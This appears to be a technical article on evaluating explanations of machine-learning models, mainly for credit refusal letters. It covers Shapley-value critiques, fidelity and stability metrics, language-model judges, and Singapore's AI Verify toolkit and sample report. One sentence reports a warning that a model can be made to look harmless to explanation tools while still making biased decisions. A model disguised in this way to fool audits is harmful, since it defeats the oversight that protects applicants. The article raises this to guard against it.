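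The theorem does not rule out all reliable explanations. Attributions recover the behaviour of a linear model exactly, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. For larger changes, the developer can query the model directly. One example from Bilodeau and colleagues tests whether a 5% change in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, moves the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 runs detect such sensitivity over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together, but many of an applicant's questions are much narrower and need only one run.

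### The critique of Shapley scores

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva raised a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They argue that even exactly computed Shapley values can give no credit to the feature that settles a prediction and some credit to one that makes no difference to it. Létoffé and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two features:

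| | Feature 2 = 0 | Feature 2 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Feature 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |

When both features are 1, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1. If all four combinations of feature values are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 when only feature 1 is known, 1.25 when only feature 2 is known, and 1 when both are. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it is revealed first and subtracts 0.25 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

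*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to models with smooth numerical outputs, assuming independent features and a uniform distribution. These proofs establish that misleading cases exist, but not how often they occur in models people use.

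A more serious objection is that Shapley values and logical relevance measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) replies that people justified the scores by promising that a feature without influence would get 0, and that it is hard to see what else the scores could mean without misleading people. The promise holds only for features that make no difference in any combination, and feature 2 makes a difference when feature 1 is 0. So the mathematics is consistent, but a reader who takes "0" to mean "played no part in my result" will be wrong.

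*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws solely to v, the function that assigns a value to each set of known features. The proposed correction keeps Shapley's formula but sets v to 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, feature 1 then gets a Shapley value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

The correction also gives a sensible answer for the small repayment model. The bank requires an output of 0.6, so either late payments or a low income alone guarantees a refusal. For an applicant with both, each feature gets 0.5, whereas SHAP gave 0.45 to the payment record and 0.25 to income. Equal scores make sense because the applicant has to change both, but they no longer show how far each feature moved the output.

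The overlap figures above use nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores. Létoffé and colleagues report "essentially no correlation" between its rankings and SHAP's, but that is too strong for the iris data. The figures also measure SHAP against nuSHAP, so they can't independently establish that SHAP is at fault. For complex models, nuSHAP checks a guarantee against only a sample of cases, so it may miss an exception. Speed is not much of an obstacle to using nuSHAP, which averaged 49 seconds per digit image, compared with 281 for SHAP.

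### Which faults can be fixed

The bank can remove much of the run-to-run variation and the most obviously impossible inputs by drawing more samples, comparing results from several random seeds, treating each category as a whole and using real applicants as the reference. These steps require little beyond computing time.

Other faults call for a different method. If a technique mostly traces outlines, more sampling won't make its heatmap depend on the network. Advice on what to change requires a counterfactual search rather than a better baseline for SHAP. If the bank wants to know which facts were enough to produce a refusal, corrected scores come closer to answering that.

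*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Suppose the bank records both gross and net income. One trained network may rely mainly on gross income, and an equally accurate one on net. A faithful ranking would order the two features differently for each network, so it would not be stable. The bank can avoid this conflict by declaring the two tied, which makes the ranking incomplete but leaves out nothing an applicant would miss.

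A feature can also receive a large share without being related to the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that do this with "suppressor" variables, which help a model cancel out irrelevant information in another feature. For example, repayment might depend on applicants' own income, but the bank records only household income and the partner's income, so its model subtracts the second from the first. If an applicant's household earns the average €70,000, but the partner earns €30,000 against an average of €20,000, household income gets no share and the partner's income gets the whole €10,000 shortfall. A letter saying that the partner earns too much would describe the model accurately but give the applicant an absurd reason. Somebody who understands the data has to turn it into "your own income is €10,000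 below average".

People disagree about how much these limits should matter in practice. *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that guarantees exist mainly for simple cases where nobody needs an explanation. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* objects to such "explainability perfectionism" and treats the criticisms mostly as guidance for research. The second view is reasonable for developers, who can check a doubtful attribution by running the model again and lose an hour if it was wrong. People refused a loan can't run the model themselves, so the bank should do that check before it sends the refusal letter.

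Huang and Hooker, writing for the Wharton business school in 2026, warn that a model can be made to look harmless to explanation tools while still making biased decisions. They advise organisations to examine the model's outputs for real groups of customers, for example by age band or location.

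## Software that scores the quality of explanations

When a bank reruns its model before sending a refusal letter, it checks one explanation. Scoring software repeats such checks over many cases and turns the results into numbers, so that a developer can compare explainers or notice when one gets worse. Quantus, one of the most comprehensive packages, offers over 30 metrics, according to *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026). The literature contains many more. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that introduced a metric or a variant of one, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. Between them, the groups measure seven properties:

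| Property | What a good score means for the bank's letters |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | The reasons match what the model computed |
| Continuity | Applicants with nearly identical files get nearly identical reasons |
| Consistency | The same file gets the same reasons whenever the explainer runs |
| Plausibility | The reasons look sensible to people |
| Parsimony | The letter is short |
| Coverage | Every refused applicant gets reasons |
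| Efficiency | The software produces the reasons quickly |

Continuity and consistency are both forms of stability. Fidelity has the most metrics, with 18 groups that measure it directly, and Dembinsky and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritise it when in doubt. But few metrics come with a threshold for a good score. A fidelity of 0.7 isn't enough for the bank to tell whether its letters are fit to send. The researchers suggest also scoring random explanations to see how much better the real ones do.

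### Removing the reasons

If an explanation names the features that mattered, removing them should change the model's output. Software tests this by replacing those features with baseline values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two common versions of the test. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the output when the software removes the named features, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when it removes all the other features, so lower is better.

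Suppose the bank's network gives a default risk of 0.9 to an applicant with late payments, a low income and high debt. The tester replaces some of these features with the values of a typical successful applicant:

| Features left unchanged | Default risk |
|---|---|
| All three | 0.9 |
| Income and debt | 0.8 |
| Late payments and debt | 0.7 |
| Late payments only | 0.7 |
| Income only | 0.2 |

A letter that names only late payments has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. A letter that names only income has a comprehensiveness of 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 and a sufficiency of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The income letter is better on comprehensiveness, and the late-payments letter is better on sufficiency. Both results are correct. Late payments are almost enough to produce the high risk on their own, but clearing them would hardly help this applicant, because a low income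 and high debt together are nearly as bad.

When an explanation ranks many features, the software can remove them one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and plot the model's output as a deletion curve. An insertion curve plots the output as the software puts the features back. If the ranking is good, the output drops quickly during deletion and recovers quickly during insertion, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. It also optimises explanations directly for these areas, which makes a high score weaker evidence of quality. Dembinsky and colleagues raise the same concern about counterfactual methods that build a metric into their search.

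The replacement values also affect the score, because they can create unrealistic cases like those that distort SHAP and LIME. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated explainers for models that read documents, tested the replacements first. It replaced between 10% and 80% of the features, chosen at random, with each candidate set of values and measured how well the model still performed. A bank could run the same test using values from an average applicant and from a typical successful applicant. Redundant features can instead make an important feature look irrelevant. If the network can infer an applicant's earnings from either gross or net income, removing one may not change the result, even though earnings decided the case.

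### Why fidelity metrics disagree

A third metric, explanation infidelity, alters the input and averages the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change, so a lower score is better. The score depends on which alterations the tester includes, as the small repayment model shows. For the applicant with a clean record and a high income, removing the record lowers the output by 0.6, removing the income lowers it by 0.4, and removing both lowers it by 0.7. LIME with a very narrow kernel gave shares of 0.6 and 0.4, which match the two single removals, while SHAP gave 0.45 and 0.25, which add up to the 0.7 for removing both.

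| Alterations | Infidelity of SHAP | Infidelity of LIME |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.0225 | 0 |
| Record, income, and both together, equally often | 0.015 | 0.03 |

LIME gets a perfect score if the tester removes one feature at a time, but it scores the worse of the two methods when the tester also removes both features together.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They attribute this to ambiguity in the explanations. If a letter gives "late payments" as the reason for a refusal, it could mean that the refusal depended on them or that they were enough to cause it. A tester can't judge whether the letter is faithful until someone decides which is meant. On this view, averaging several metrics would not get closer to the true fidelity. The developer has to choose the claim that suits the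 letter's purpose and test that.

Their main example comes from US lending law, which requires creditors to give refused applicants the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant and an approved reference profile among groups of related features. The lender then lists the groups with the largest shares in a letter to the applicant. For example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit might raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a letter with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender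 had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

That letter would fail the invented bank's own fidelity requirement, which replaces one input at a time. But when two features are both bad and either alone would trigger a penalty, the bank's test credits neither, because replacing one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a rule that settles this. They are more definite about the baseline, which they say should be someone who only just qualified, because an applicant wants to know where they fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

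How often metrics disagree in practice is less clear. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which the method that ranked highest on one fidelity metric often ranked lowest on another. Results were more encouraging when Saifullah and colleagues tested 13 explainers with 17 metrics on eight document datasets. Several fidelity metrics agreed moderately or strongly, though the researchers judged two unreliable, including a version of infidelity that uses a noisy baseline. Occlusion, which covers parts of the input and records the effect, did best overall, which may be because many fidelity metrics work the same way. Metrics that remove features in the same way can also agree with each other because they have the same faults.

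### Stability

To measure continuity, the software changes the input slightly, generates a new explanation and compares it with the original, for example by correlating the feature rankings or counting the top features they share. To measure consistency, it keeps the same input and changes the random seed.

An explainer can score perfectly on both measures and still be useless. If every letter gave late payments as the reason, no small change to an applicant's file would alter it. A faithful explanation has to change when the model's reasoning does. If the network treats incomes below €30,000 differently, applicants earning €29,900 and €30,100 may need different letters. The bank should assess stability together with fidelity, and check whether the model's output also changed before counting a changed explanation as a fault.

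### Tests with a known answer

The most direct test of an explanation would compare it with the correct attributions, but *AGOP-IxG* (2026) points out that nobody knows these for real tabular data. Researchers often rely instead on agreement between explainers or on the opinion of domain experts. *AGOP-IxG* calls this circular, and two explainers can both be wrong even when they agree.

Researchers can use artificial data to test explanations against known answers. XAI-Bench, for instance, draws random features and computes the outcome from a linear, non-linear or step-shaped formula, so the importance of each feature is known. *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) used it to compare a new method with SHAP, LIME and random importances. *AGOP-IxG* adds noise features unrelated to the outcome and measures how much of the attribution goes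 to them. Dembinsky and colleagues found 119 publications that evaluate explanations against known answers, more than for any other approach they found.

The formula describes the data, but the explainer is supposed to describe the model. If a network picks up a noise feature during training, a faithful explainer will lose points for reporting it. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by using handcrafted models whose behaviour is known in advance. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) derives the correct answer from how the trained model responds to interventions. It also points out that a feature's importance in a non-linear formula can vary from case to case, so a single overall ranking is a poor standard for judging local explanations.

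For images, the "right answer" is often a region that people have marked. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that such tests tend to measure plausibility, and that a heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image may score well.

Benchmark suites built on real data lack known correct explanations to score against. Afful's ExplainBench scores SHAP, LIME and DiCE on fidelity, sparsity (how few features an explanation uses) and stability, and includes LendingClub's loan data. A lender can use it to compare methods, but according to *XAI-Units*, such metrics usually give only a rough indication of a method's relative performance.

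The bank can test an explainer on its old formula, for which the correct contributions are known. If an explainer uses the average applicant as its baseline but doesn't reproduce the 15, 5 and 4 points for late payments, income and debt, it is faulty or badly configured. An explainer that passes this test may still fail on the network, which probably contains interactions that the formula lacks.

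### Four criteria and a mammogram study

A developer who has to report results needs a shorter list than 41. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria for medical devices. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates such devices. They want developers to assess the criteria in this order:

1. **Consistency:** explanations stay similar when the input changes slightly, for instance because a patient moved.
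2. **Plausibility:** explanations match what experts regard as relevant.
3. **Fidelity:** explanations reflect how the model reached its output.
4. **Usefulness:** explanations help people do the task better or faster.

The results go on a scorecard, along with a description of the method, its intended users, its known failures and how the developer validated it. The framework has no pass marks, so developers have to set and justify thresholds for each application.

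Lago and colleagues tried the first three criteria on two heatmap methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM. They used 150 artificial mammograms, half of which contained one lesion at a known position. The model had learned to detect lesions with a radius of 7 mm, and they tested it on 5 mm lesions to make the task harder.

In the consistency tests, the heatmaps changed noticeably when the researchers varied the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Some of the rotations were large, up to 50 degrees. On plausibility, Ablation CAM matched the true lesion positions much better than Eigen CAM. It also had higher fidelity. When the researchers disturbed the model or masked the most highlighted region, Ablation CAM's heatmaps changed and the model's accuracy fell. Masking the region that Eigen CAM highlighted most left accuracy largely intact, which suggests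 that the model hadn't depended on that region.

One of the researchers' examples of high fidelity is less convincing. Removing the most highlighted region changed the heatmap a great deal but not the model's prediction. Under the deletion test they describe, an unchanged prediction should count against the explanation.

The order of the criteria is a bigger problem. Lago and colleagues use the early tests to filter out poor explanations before anyone pays for a study with doctors. But they also describe a classifier that distinguishes sick from healthy patients using information in the image background. A faithful heatmap for that classifier would look implausible, as with the hospital label on the X-rays, so a developer who followed the order strictly could discard it before testing its fidelity. Testing fidelity first avoids this. If a faithful explanation then looks implausible, the developer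 knows to examine the model.

The case study leaves out usefulness. Measuring it requires medical professionals to do the task with and without the explanation. Such studies can produce unexpected results. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% more time with detailed graphs than with ordinary heatmaps. An interactive version of the graphs cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%.

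Few researchers test explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers with keywords about explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in an evaluation, and 128 (0.7% of the total) reported a human study. The figure probably overstates the problem, because some of the other papers may never have claimed that people would understand their explanations, but only a very large correction would make human testing look common.

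### Language models as judges

Because human studies are slow and expensive, *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could stand in for human readers. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from SHAP, LIME, DiCE, partial dependence plots and permutation importance, which measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature. It scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities while playing a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, producing 138,016 ratings. Text-only explanations averaged 5.70 for clarity but 2.89 for actionability, which is how much they help someone decide what to do next. Ratings were generally lowest when GPT-5.4 played the end user.

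The researchers then asked 48 people to rate six explanations of the predictions that two models made about the same telephone customer. Four of the explanations were text-only, which gave 32 pairs of average human and machine ratings across the eight qualities. The rank correlation between them was 0.693. Because the pairs mix different qualities, the correlation could be high simply because people and GPT-5.4 both rate explanations higher for clarity than for actionability, even if they disagree about which explanation is best. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.894 for actionability, but each of these figures rests on only four explanations, so neither is strong evidence of agreement or disagreement.

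GPT-5.4 also rated faithfulness, but it could not check this because it could not run the model. It saw only the explanation, a few of the customer's details, and the names of the model type and the explainer. Its faithfulness ratings barely correlated with a feature-removal metric (−0.127), and the type of explainer accounted for most of the variation in them, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating the reputation of SHAP and LIME. The ratings correlated much more strongly with stability (up to 0.749), but the researchers acknowledge that this may be partly because SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated than LIME.

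Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues present the method as a way to screen explanations before human studies, not to replace those studies. That seems about right for a bank. A language model could compare thirty drafts of a refusal letter for clarity overnight, and the bank could then test the best two with applicants. To check fidelity, the bank should use software that can query the credit model rather than the language model.

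### The Trust Score

Some researchers combine several metrics into one number. In *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026) propose a Trust Score that averages stability and fidelity. They tested it on a dataset about malnutrition in Madagascar with 253 records and 83 features. They trained a random forest, XGBoost and a neural network, explained each with SHAP and LIME, and repeated this with versions of the models constrained to reduce overfitting.

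For stability, they add small random noise to a record ten times and measure how far the explanation moves. For fidelity, they replace the k highest-ranked features with their averages and calculate

Fₖ = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features masked)| / |f(x)|

They repeat this for k = 3, 5, 10, 41 and 82 and take the mean. The fraction is the relative change in the model's output, so if masking the top features changes nothing, the fraction is 0 and the fidelity is 1. Ralinirina and colleagues interpret the score the opposite way, saying that a value near 1 means masking "noticeably shifts the prediction". Their own results show that the software followed the formula, because the scores for the random forest and the neural network are lower with 82 features masked than with three. If the researchers' interpretation were right, masking nearly all the features would change these models'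 output less than masking three.

Subtracting the published scores from 1 recovers the average change in the output:

| Model and explainer | Change with top 3 masked | Change with top 82 masked |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, LIME | 1.6% | 26.6% |
| Neural network, SHAP | 16.1% | 26.5% |
| XGBoost, LIME | 37.8% | 38.0% |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 38.0% | 38.0% |

LIME's score of 0.984 on the neural network is therefore a change of 1.6%. An output of 0.90 would move by about 0.014. The researchers conclude that LIME's top three features are "genuinely important" to the network, but the figure suggests that masking them hardly mattered. Masking SHAP's top three moved the output ten times as far. This doesn't prove that LIME did badly, because the paper reports no comparison with random features. If masking three of the 83 features at random typically moved the output by 0.3%, LIME would have done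 better than chance.

The XGBoost score stayed at 0.620, meaning the output changed by 38%, whether the researchers masked three features or 82. They attribute this to an overconfident model whose output changes by a similar amount whichever features they remove. The results fit at least as well with XGBoost relying on a few features that both explainers rank in the top three. Masking three random features would help distinguish the two explanations. If the output again changed by 38%, the metric would be useless for this model, whereas a very small change would be evidence that both explainers had found the features XGBoost relies on.

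The reversed reading also affects the Trust Score, which counts a high Fₖ as good. On the neural network, LIME gets 0.81 and SHAP 0.73. If fidelity is instead defined as the relative change, SHAP scores higher, at 0.47 to LIME's 0.43. The original XGBoost with SHAP, at 0.68, would then replace the constrained random forest with SHAP as the best of all twelve combinations.

Even that result would be suspect, because the stability half of the score can reward blank explanations. For some records, SHAP gave every feature in the XGBoost model an importance of zero, which left the explanation blank. The researchers add a tiny constant to each value so that the software can still compare explanations. Two blank explanations then count as identical, so a record whose explanation stays blank under noise gets the maximum stability score. Ralinirina and colleagues rightly treat the blank explanations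 as a warning sign, but XGBoost with SHAP still has the highest stability in their study, at 0.978.

### When a single score helps and when it hides

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) proposes a measure for deployed systems called "explainability debt", the share of decisions whose explanations fall below a quality threshold. The quality score has three weighted parts: how much of the prediction the top features account for (0.5), how well SHAP and LIME agree (0.3), and how similar the explanations of comparable decisions remain from week to week (0.2). None of these parts tests whether removing a feature changes the output, and SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both are working correctly.

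The figures in Pathak's case study of a fraud detector are also inconsistent. The debt rises from 0.11 to 0.23 in a year, supposedly at 0.008 a week, but that rate would add 0.416 over 52 weeks and bring the debt to about 0.53. The reported rise of 0.12 is closer to 0.002 a week. Pathak also says that the system crossed its limit of 0.25 in week 52, when the reported debt was 0.23. The claim that the trend predicted a failed audit six months ahead therefore has little support.

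Tracking a single score over time is still reasonable. If a bank measures the same property in the same way every week, a sudden drop shows that something has changed, even if nobody knows what a good level would be. A single score also works well in an automatic test that blocks the release of a new version of the explainer if its fidelity falls.

Combining different properties is riskier, because a high score on one can offset a low score on another. An explainer that gives late payments as the reason for every refusal might have a stability of 1.0 and a fidelity of 0.2. Its average would be 0.6, the same as for an explainer that scores 0.6 on both. The harmonic mean, which some researchers prefer, gives low values more influence and would reduce the first explainer's score to 0.33. Dembinsky and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine metrics. A minimum for each property is easier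 to defend. With a combined score, developers may also be tempted to adjust the weights after seeing the results.

The bank's developer could give the model validator separate results in units they both understand. For example, replacing the two facts named in a letter might raise the applicant's score by 22 points on average, compared with 3 points for two random facts. The letter might name the same two facts in 96 of 100 repeat runs, and 17 of 20 applicants might understand it. If the 22-point gain fell to 8 after the next retraining, the validator would know to check the explainer's fidelity before anyone rewrote the letter.

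## Combining guidance, questions and software in one assessment

Before a bank releases a credit model, somebody has to read the requirements, completed questionnaires and test results together. Singapore's AI Verify combines a checklist and software tests in one report. Two government agencies launched it in 2022, and the checklist has also covered generative AI since May 2025, according to the *AI Verify Testing Framework*.

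### From principle to evidence

AI Verify divides each of its 11 principles into outcomes, the processes that should achieve them, and the evidence a company should keep. For one of the two items under explainability, the chain looks like this:

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Principle | Explainability |
| Outcome | The company shows a preference for models that can better explain their output or are interpretable by default |
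| Process | If it chooses a less explainable model, it documents the rationale, risks and trade-offs. It also applies explanation techniques as part of continuous improvement |
| Evidence | Internal documents on what it considered when choosing the model |

The company then answers "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and can add details. The evidence covers only the choice of model, so it is narrower than the process. A company could answer "yes" without having applied an explanation technique. The wording is also awkward for a company that chose an interpretable model, since the process only covers what to document when a company chose another kind of model.

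The other item applies only to traditional AI, which predicts or classifies instead of generating content. The company runs a tool that calculates feature contributions and keeps the results as evidence. AI Verify doesn't require the results to be faithful or stable, so a chart from a badly configured explainer would meet the requirement. The checklist on the framework's website shows only one explainability check, apparently because it leaves out items for traditional AI. The PDF has both, so it is the better source for a lender.

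Several items that matter for explanations come under other principles, such as telling people which factors led to a decision (transparency) and logging inputs and outputs (reproducibility). A bank could therefore complete both explainability items without giving a refused applicant any reason for the decision.

### What the toolkit takes in and computes

The AI Verify toolkit tests traditional models for fairness, robustness and explainability. It treats the model as a black box. The AI Verify Foundation lists tabular and image models as the supported types. The user supplies the model, test data and settings, and completes the checklist separately.

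The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* describes a process in which users first choose the charts and summaries for each page of their report, and the software then requests only the files and answers needed to fill them. This saves work, but it can lead a team to choose tests because a template includes them. For example, the standard summary for classification models requires a SHAP test, which shows average feature contributions, but not a test of whether applicants get the right reasons.

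The SHAP test can produce a global or a local explanation. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *SHAP Toolbox*, the local option explains "a random data point". A loan officer who needs to explain a particular refusal would need a workaround, perhaps giving the software a test file that contains only that applicant.

The user also chooses the background data, which serves as the baseline, and how many rows to sample from it. The documentation gives 25 rows as an example. The AI Verify Foundation's tutorial *7 provide test args* uses 100 and explains that entering 0 uses the whole file. The tutorial also uses the same credit file for testing and background data.

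The sample size can change the reasons in a letter. Under the bank's old formula, the refused applicant lost 5 points for an income €5,000 below the average and 4 points for debt. If applicants' incomes have a standard deviation of €20,000, the average income of 25 random applicants has a standard error of €4,000, so the points lost for income would fall below 1 or above 9 in about a third of draws. Even if the sample's average debt were exactly right, the applicant would lose more points for debt than for income in about 40% of draws, or about 31% with samples of 100. A bank that uses the test for individual reasons should enter 0 or keep a fixed file of reference applicants.

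The output file has a separate SHAP value for every feature in every sampled case, which shows whether the feature raised or lowered the model's output. The standard global chart averages the absolute values, so it shows that income mattered but not in which direction. A developer who wants to check the reasons for individual cases should therefore use the file.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) explains that the toolkit verifies claimed performance and "does not define ethical standards". The toolkit doesn't issue a pass or fail. Under AI Verify, how explainable a system must be depends on the audience, the purpose and the harm that a wrong output could cause. This is reasonable for a tool meant for many industries, but it means the company must supply the claim to be verified. If the bank has never stated how often its letters should give the right reasons, the software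 has no claim about the letters to verify.

### Reading the sample report

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023) is a 71-page sample report that uses mock data and an invented company whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. Of the 85 process checks, the company answers "yes" to 32 and "no" to 29, and marks 24 "not applicable".

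These counts do not show how a real company behaves. Under ten of the eleven principles, the answers repeat in the order "yes", "no", "not applicable", and every entry in the details field is placeholder text. The sample is still a useful test of the format because it shows which contradictions a finished report can contain without a warning.

The summary page lists three out of three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished. The explainability page has one process check, to which the company answers "no" without giving a reason. The automatic commentary includes a warning that the company may be unable to tell stakeholders how the model reaches its recommendations.

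On the next page, a SHAP chart ranks eight features: loan amount, income, age, gender, race, home ownership, prior count and loan interest. According to the commentary, they contribute 100% towards the model's predictions. An annex describes the test more modestly, as establishing whether explanations "can be generated for a given model". That answers only the first of an assessor's four questions, whether an explanation exists.

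The model's file name identifies it as a logistic regression, so the "no" on model choice is less worrying than it looks. With eight inputs, the model is just eight weights and a constant. The company chose an interpretable model but had not documented the choice, which it could fix with a one-page memo. The automatic advice is instead to document why it chose a less explainable approach.

Printing the weights would also have been more informative than the chart. The robustness page shows an applicant whose race is coded as the number 2. If the model uses that code as an ordinary number, it has a single weight for race, and moving from category 0 to 1 has the same effect as moving from 1 to 2. A developer who saw one weight for race would probably spot the mistake, but the chart's bar for race looks the same whether or not the code is used as a number.

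The robustness page also shows that the model has only eight features. The "top eight" are therefore all of its features, and their shares would add up to 100% for almost any eight-feature model, regardless of its quality.

The model may be very bad, since the robustness page gives its accuracy as 50%, about what tossing a coin would achieve. Always predicting the more common outcome would do at least as well. The SHAP chart may still describe the model faithfully, because a model that has learned nothing useful can respond strongly to loan amount. But a reader who sees only the chart could easily conclude that loan amount helps to predict default.

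The robustness test adds noise to the data, and accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. One of the altered applicants has an age of 0 and a gender of 233,600. The annex warns that the method was designed for images and hasn't been well tested on tables, so the fall is weak evidence of how the model would cope with ordinary errors in an application. The annex also describes the performance on the two datasets as "the same", directly below the two accuracy figures.

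The chart ranks gender fourth and race fifth, ahead of home ownership. The fairness test compares error rates by gender but not by race. It finds small gaps, which are less reassuring at 50% accuracy because a coin toss would also produce small gaps if men and women repaid equally often. Some of the gaps are also inconsistent with each other. The shares of correct and incorrect predictions among predicted positives must add up to 100%, so the gap between men and women must be the same size for both, but the annex gives 0.026 for one and 0.04 for the other.

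One check describes sensitive features as ones that developers should keep out of training and use only to evaluate fairness. The company marks this check "not applicable", although the chart shows the model using two such features. The advice under the chart could make matters worse by allowing a company to group features it does not want to disclose into "more generic categories which are non-sensitive". A lender that grouped race and gender under "personal details" would hide the information applicants need most.

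The remaining contradictions are in the process checks:

| Evidence the check requires | Answer |
|---|---|
| The company tells users which factors led to a decision | No |
| It documents its considerations when choosing the model | No |
| It records how it arrived at the final model | Yes |
| It links each result to the model and code behind it | No |
| It logs the model's inputs and outputs | Not applicable |
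| It has a strategy for independent oversight | Not applicable |
| Several teams review performance, explainability and fairness results | Not applicable |

A real company with these answers would have calculated explanations but given applicants no reasons, and it would have assigned no group to compare the results. It also could not reliably reconstruct an old decision. The answer "not applicable" is hard to justify for a lender's logs. The report's summary lists logging among the criteria that the company "did not implement" fully, so a check that really doesn't apply would look like a failure there.

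### A sequence for development

A team can catch most of these problems earlier if it uses the checklist throughout development. AI Verify has items for every stage, but the team has to add the pass conditions.

| Stage | Relevant AI Verify item | What the bank adds |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Consult end users early | A named reader, a baseline and a pass mark |
| Model choice | Document rationale, risks and trade-offs | An interpretable model trained on the same data |
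| Each build | Calculate feature contributions | Tests that can stop the build |
| Trial with readers | Test user instructions and collect feedback | Letters about real model outputs |
| Sign-off | Use reviewers who did not train or deploy the model | One person with authority to refuse |
| After retraining | Review changes in code, inputs and outputs | The same cases as before, for comparison |

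The AI Verify item on early consultation covers telling users how the company will use the technology, but the bank should also find out what users need. Before training a model, the bank could show ten past applicants an invented refusal letter and ask what they would do next. If most would check their payment record for errors, the explainability requirement should cover whether the letter gives enough detail to do so.

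**Model choice.** When the team compares an interpretable model with a more complex one, it should also compare both with a rule that always predicts the more common outcome. This would have exposed the sample model's weakness immediately. *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information*, from the UK regulator, the ICO, contains similar advice that organisations should justify using "challenger" models alongside more interpretable ones. The bank should write the memo whichever model it picks. Otherwise, an assessor a year later won't know whether the team compared the alternatives or just used what it had.

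**Each build.** Developers assemble a new version of the software, called a build, whenever they change the code. They can run the SHAP test automatically each time, because AI Verify's *aiverify shap toolbox* installs separately and works from the command line. A finished chart shouldn't count as a pass, so the bank could stop the build if any of these conditions fails:

- The model's inputs include no field that the bank's policy forbids, such as race.
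- The model beats the simple rule by the margin set in advance.
- The feature shares add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline.
- The letters meet the bank's fidelity requirement, with at least 95 of 100 correct.

The bank should use the same 100 refusals for every build. If the letters are right 97% of the time and the software draws a new sample for each build, each build will have about an 8% chance of failing the last test through sampling alone. Over 20 builds, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81%, and developers will soon learn to ignore the alarms. However, developers can gradually tune the explainer to a fixed sample, so the validator should draw a fresh one before sign-off.

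**Trial with readers.** The trial comes after the automated tests because there is little point in asking applicants whether they understand a false letter. NIST suggests documenting whether an organisation has tested that its user interfaces "served their intended purposes". A refusal letter should help applicants find errors in their files, so some of the sample files should contain one. AI Verify recommends that feedback exercises be run by people not directly involved in developing the model. This is sensible because a developer sitting next to an applicant will be tempted to explain the letter. If the trial leads to new wording, the bank should rerun the automated tests in case it leaves out a reason.

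AI Verify calls for a review that presents performance, explainability and fairness results in terms that technical, legal, product and ethics teams can understand. The ICO's checklist adds that responsibility for validating explainability should be clear. This is a useful addition to the review, because a committee can discuss a weak result without anyone feeling responsible for it. Before sign-off, the validator should receive the model version, the background data, the results and a list of failed tests, including those the team later fixed.

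The bank could also hire an outside tester. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a programme that accredits testing firms for 12 months at a time. The accreditation covers technical testing but not process or audit governance, so someone else would still need to check the bank's documents against the tester's results.

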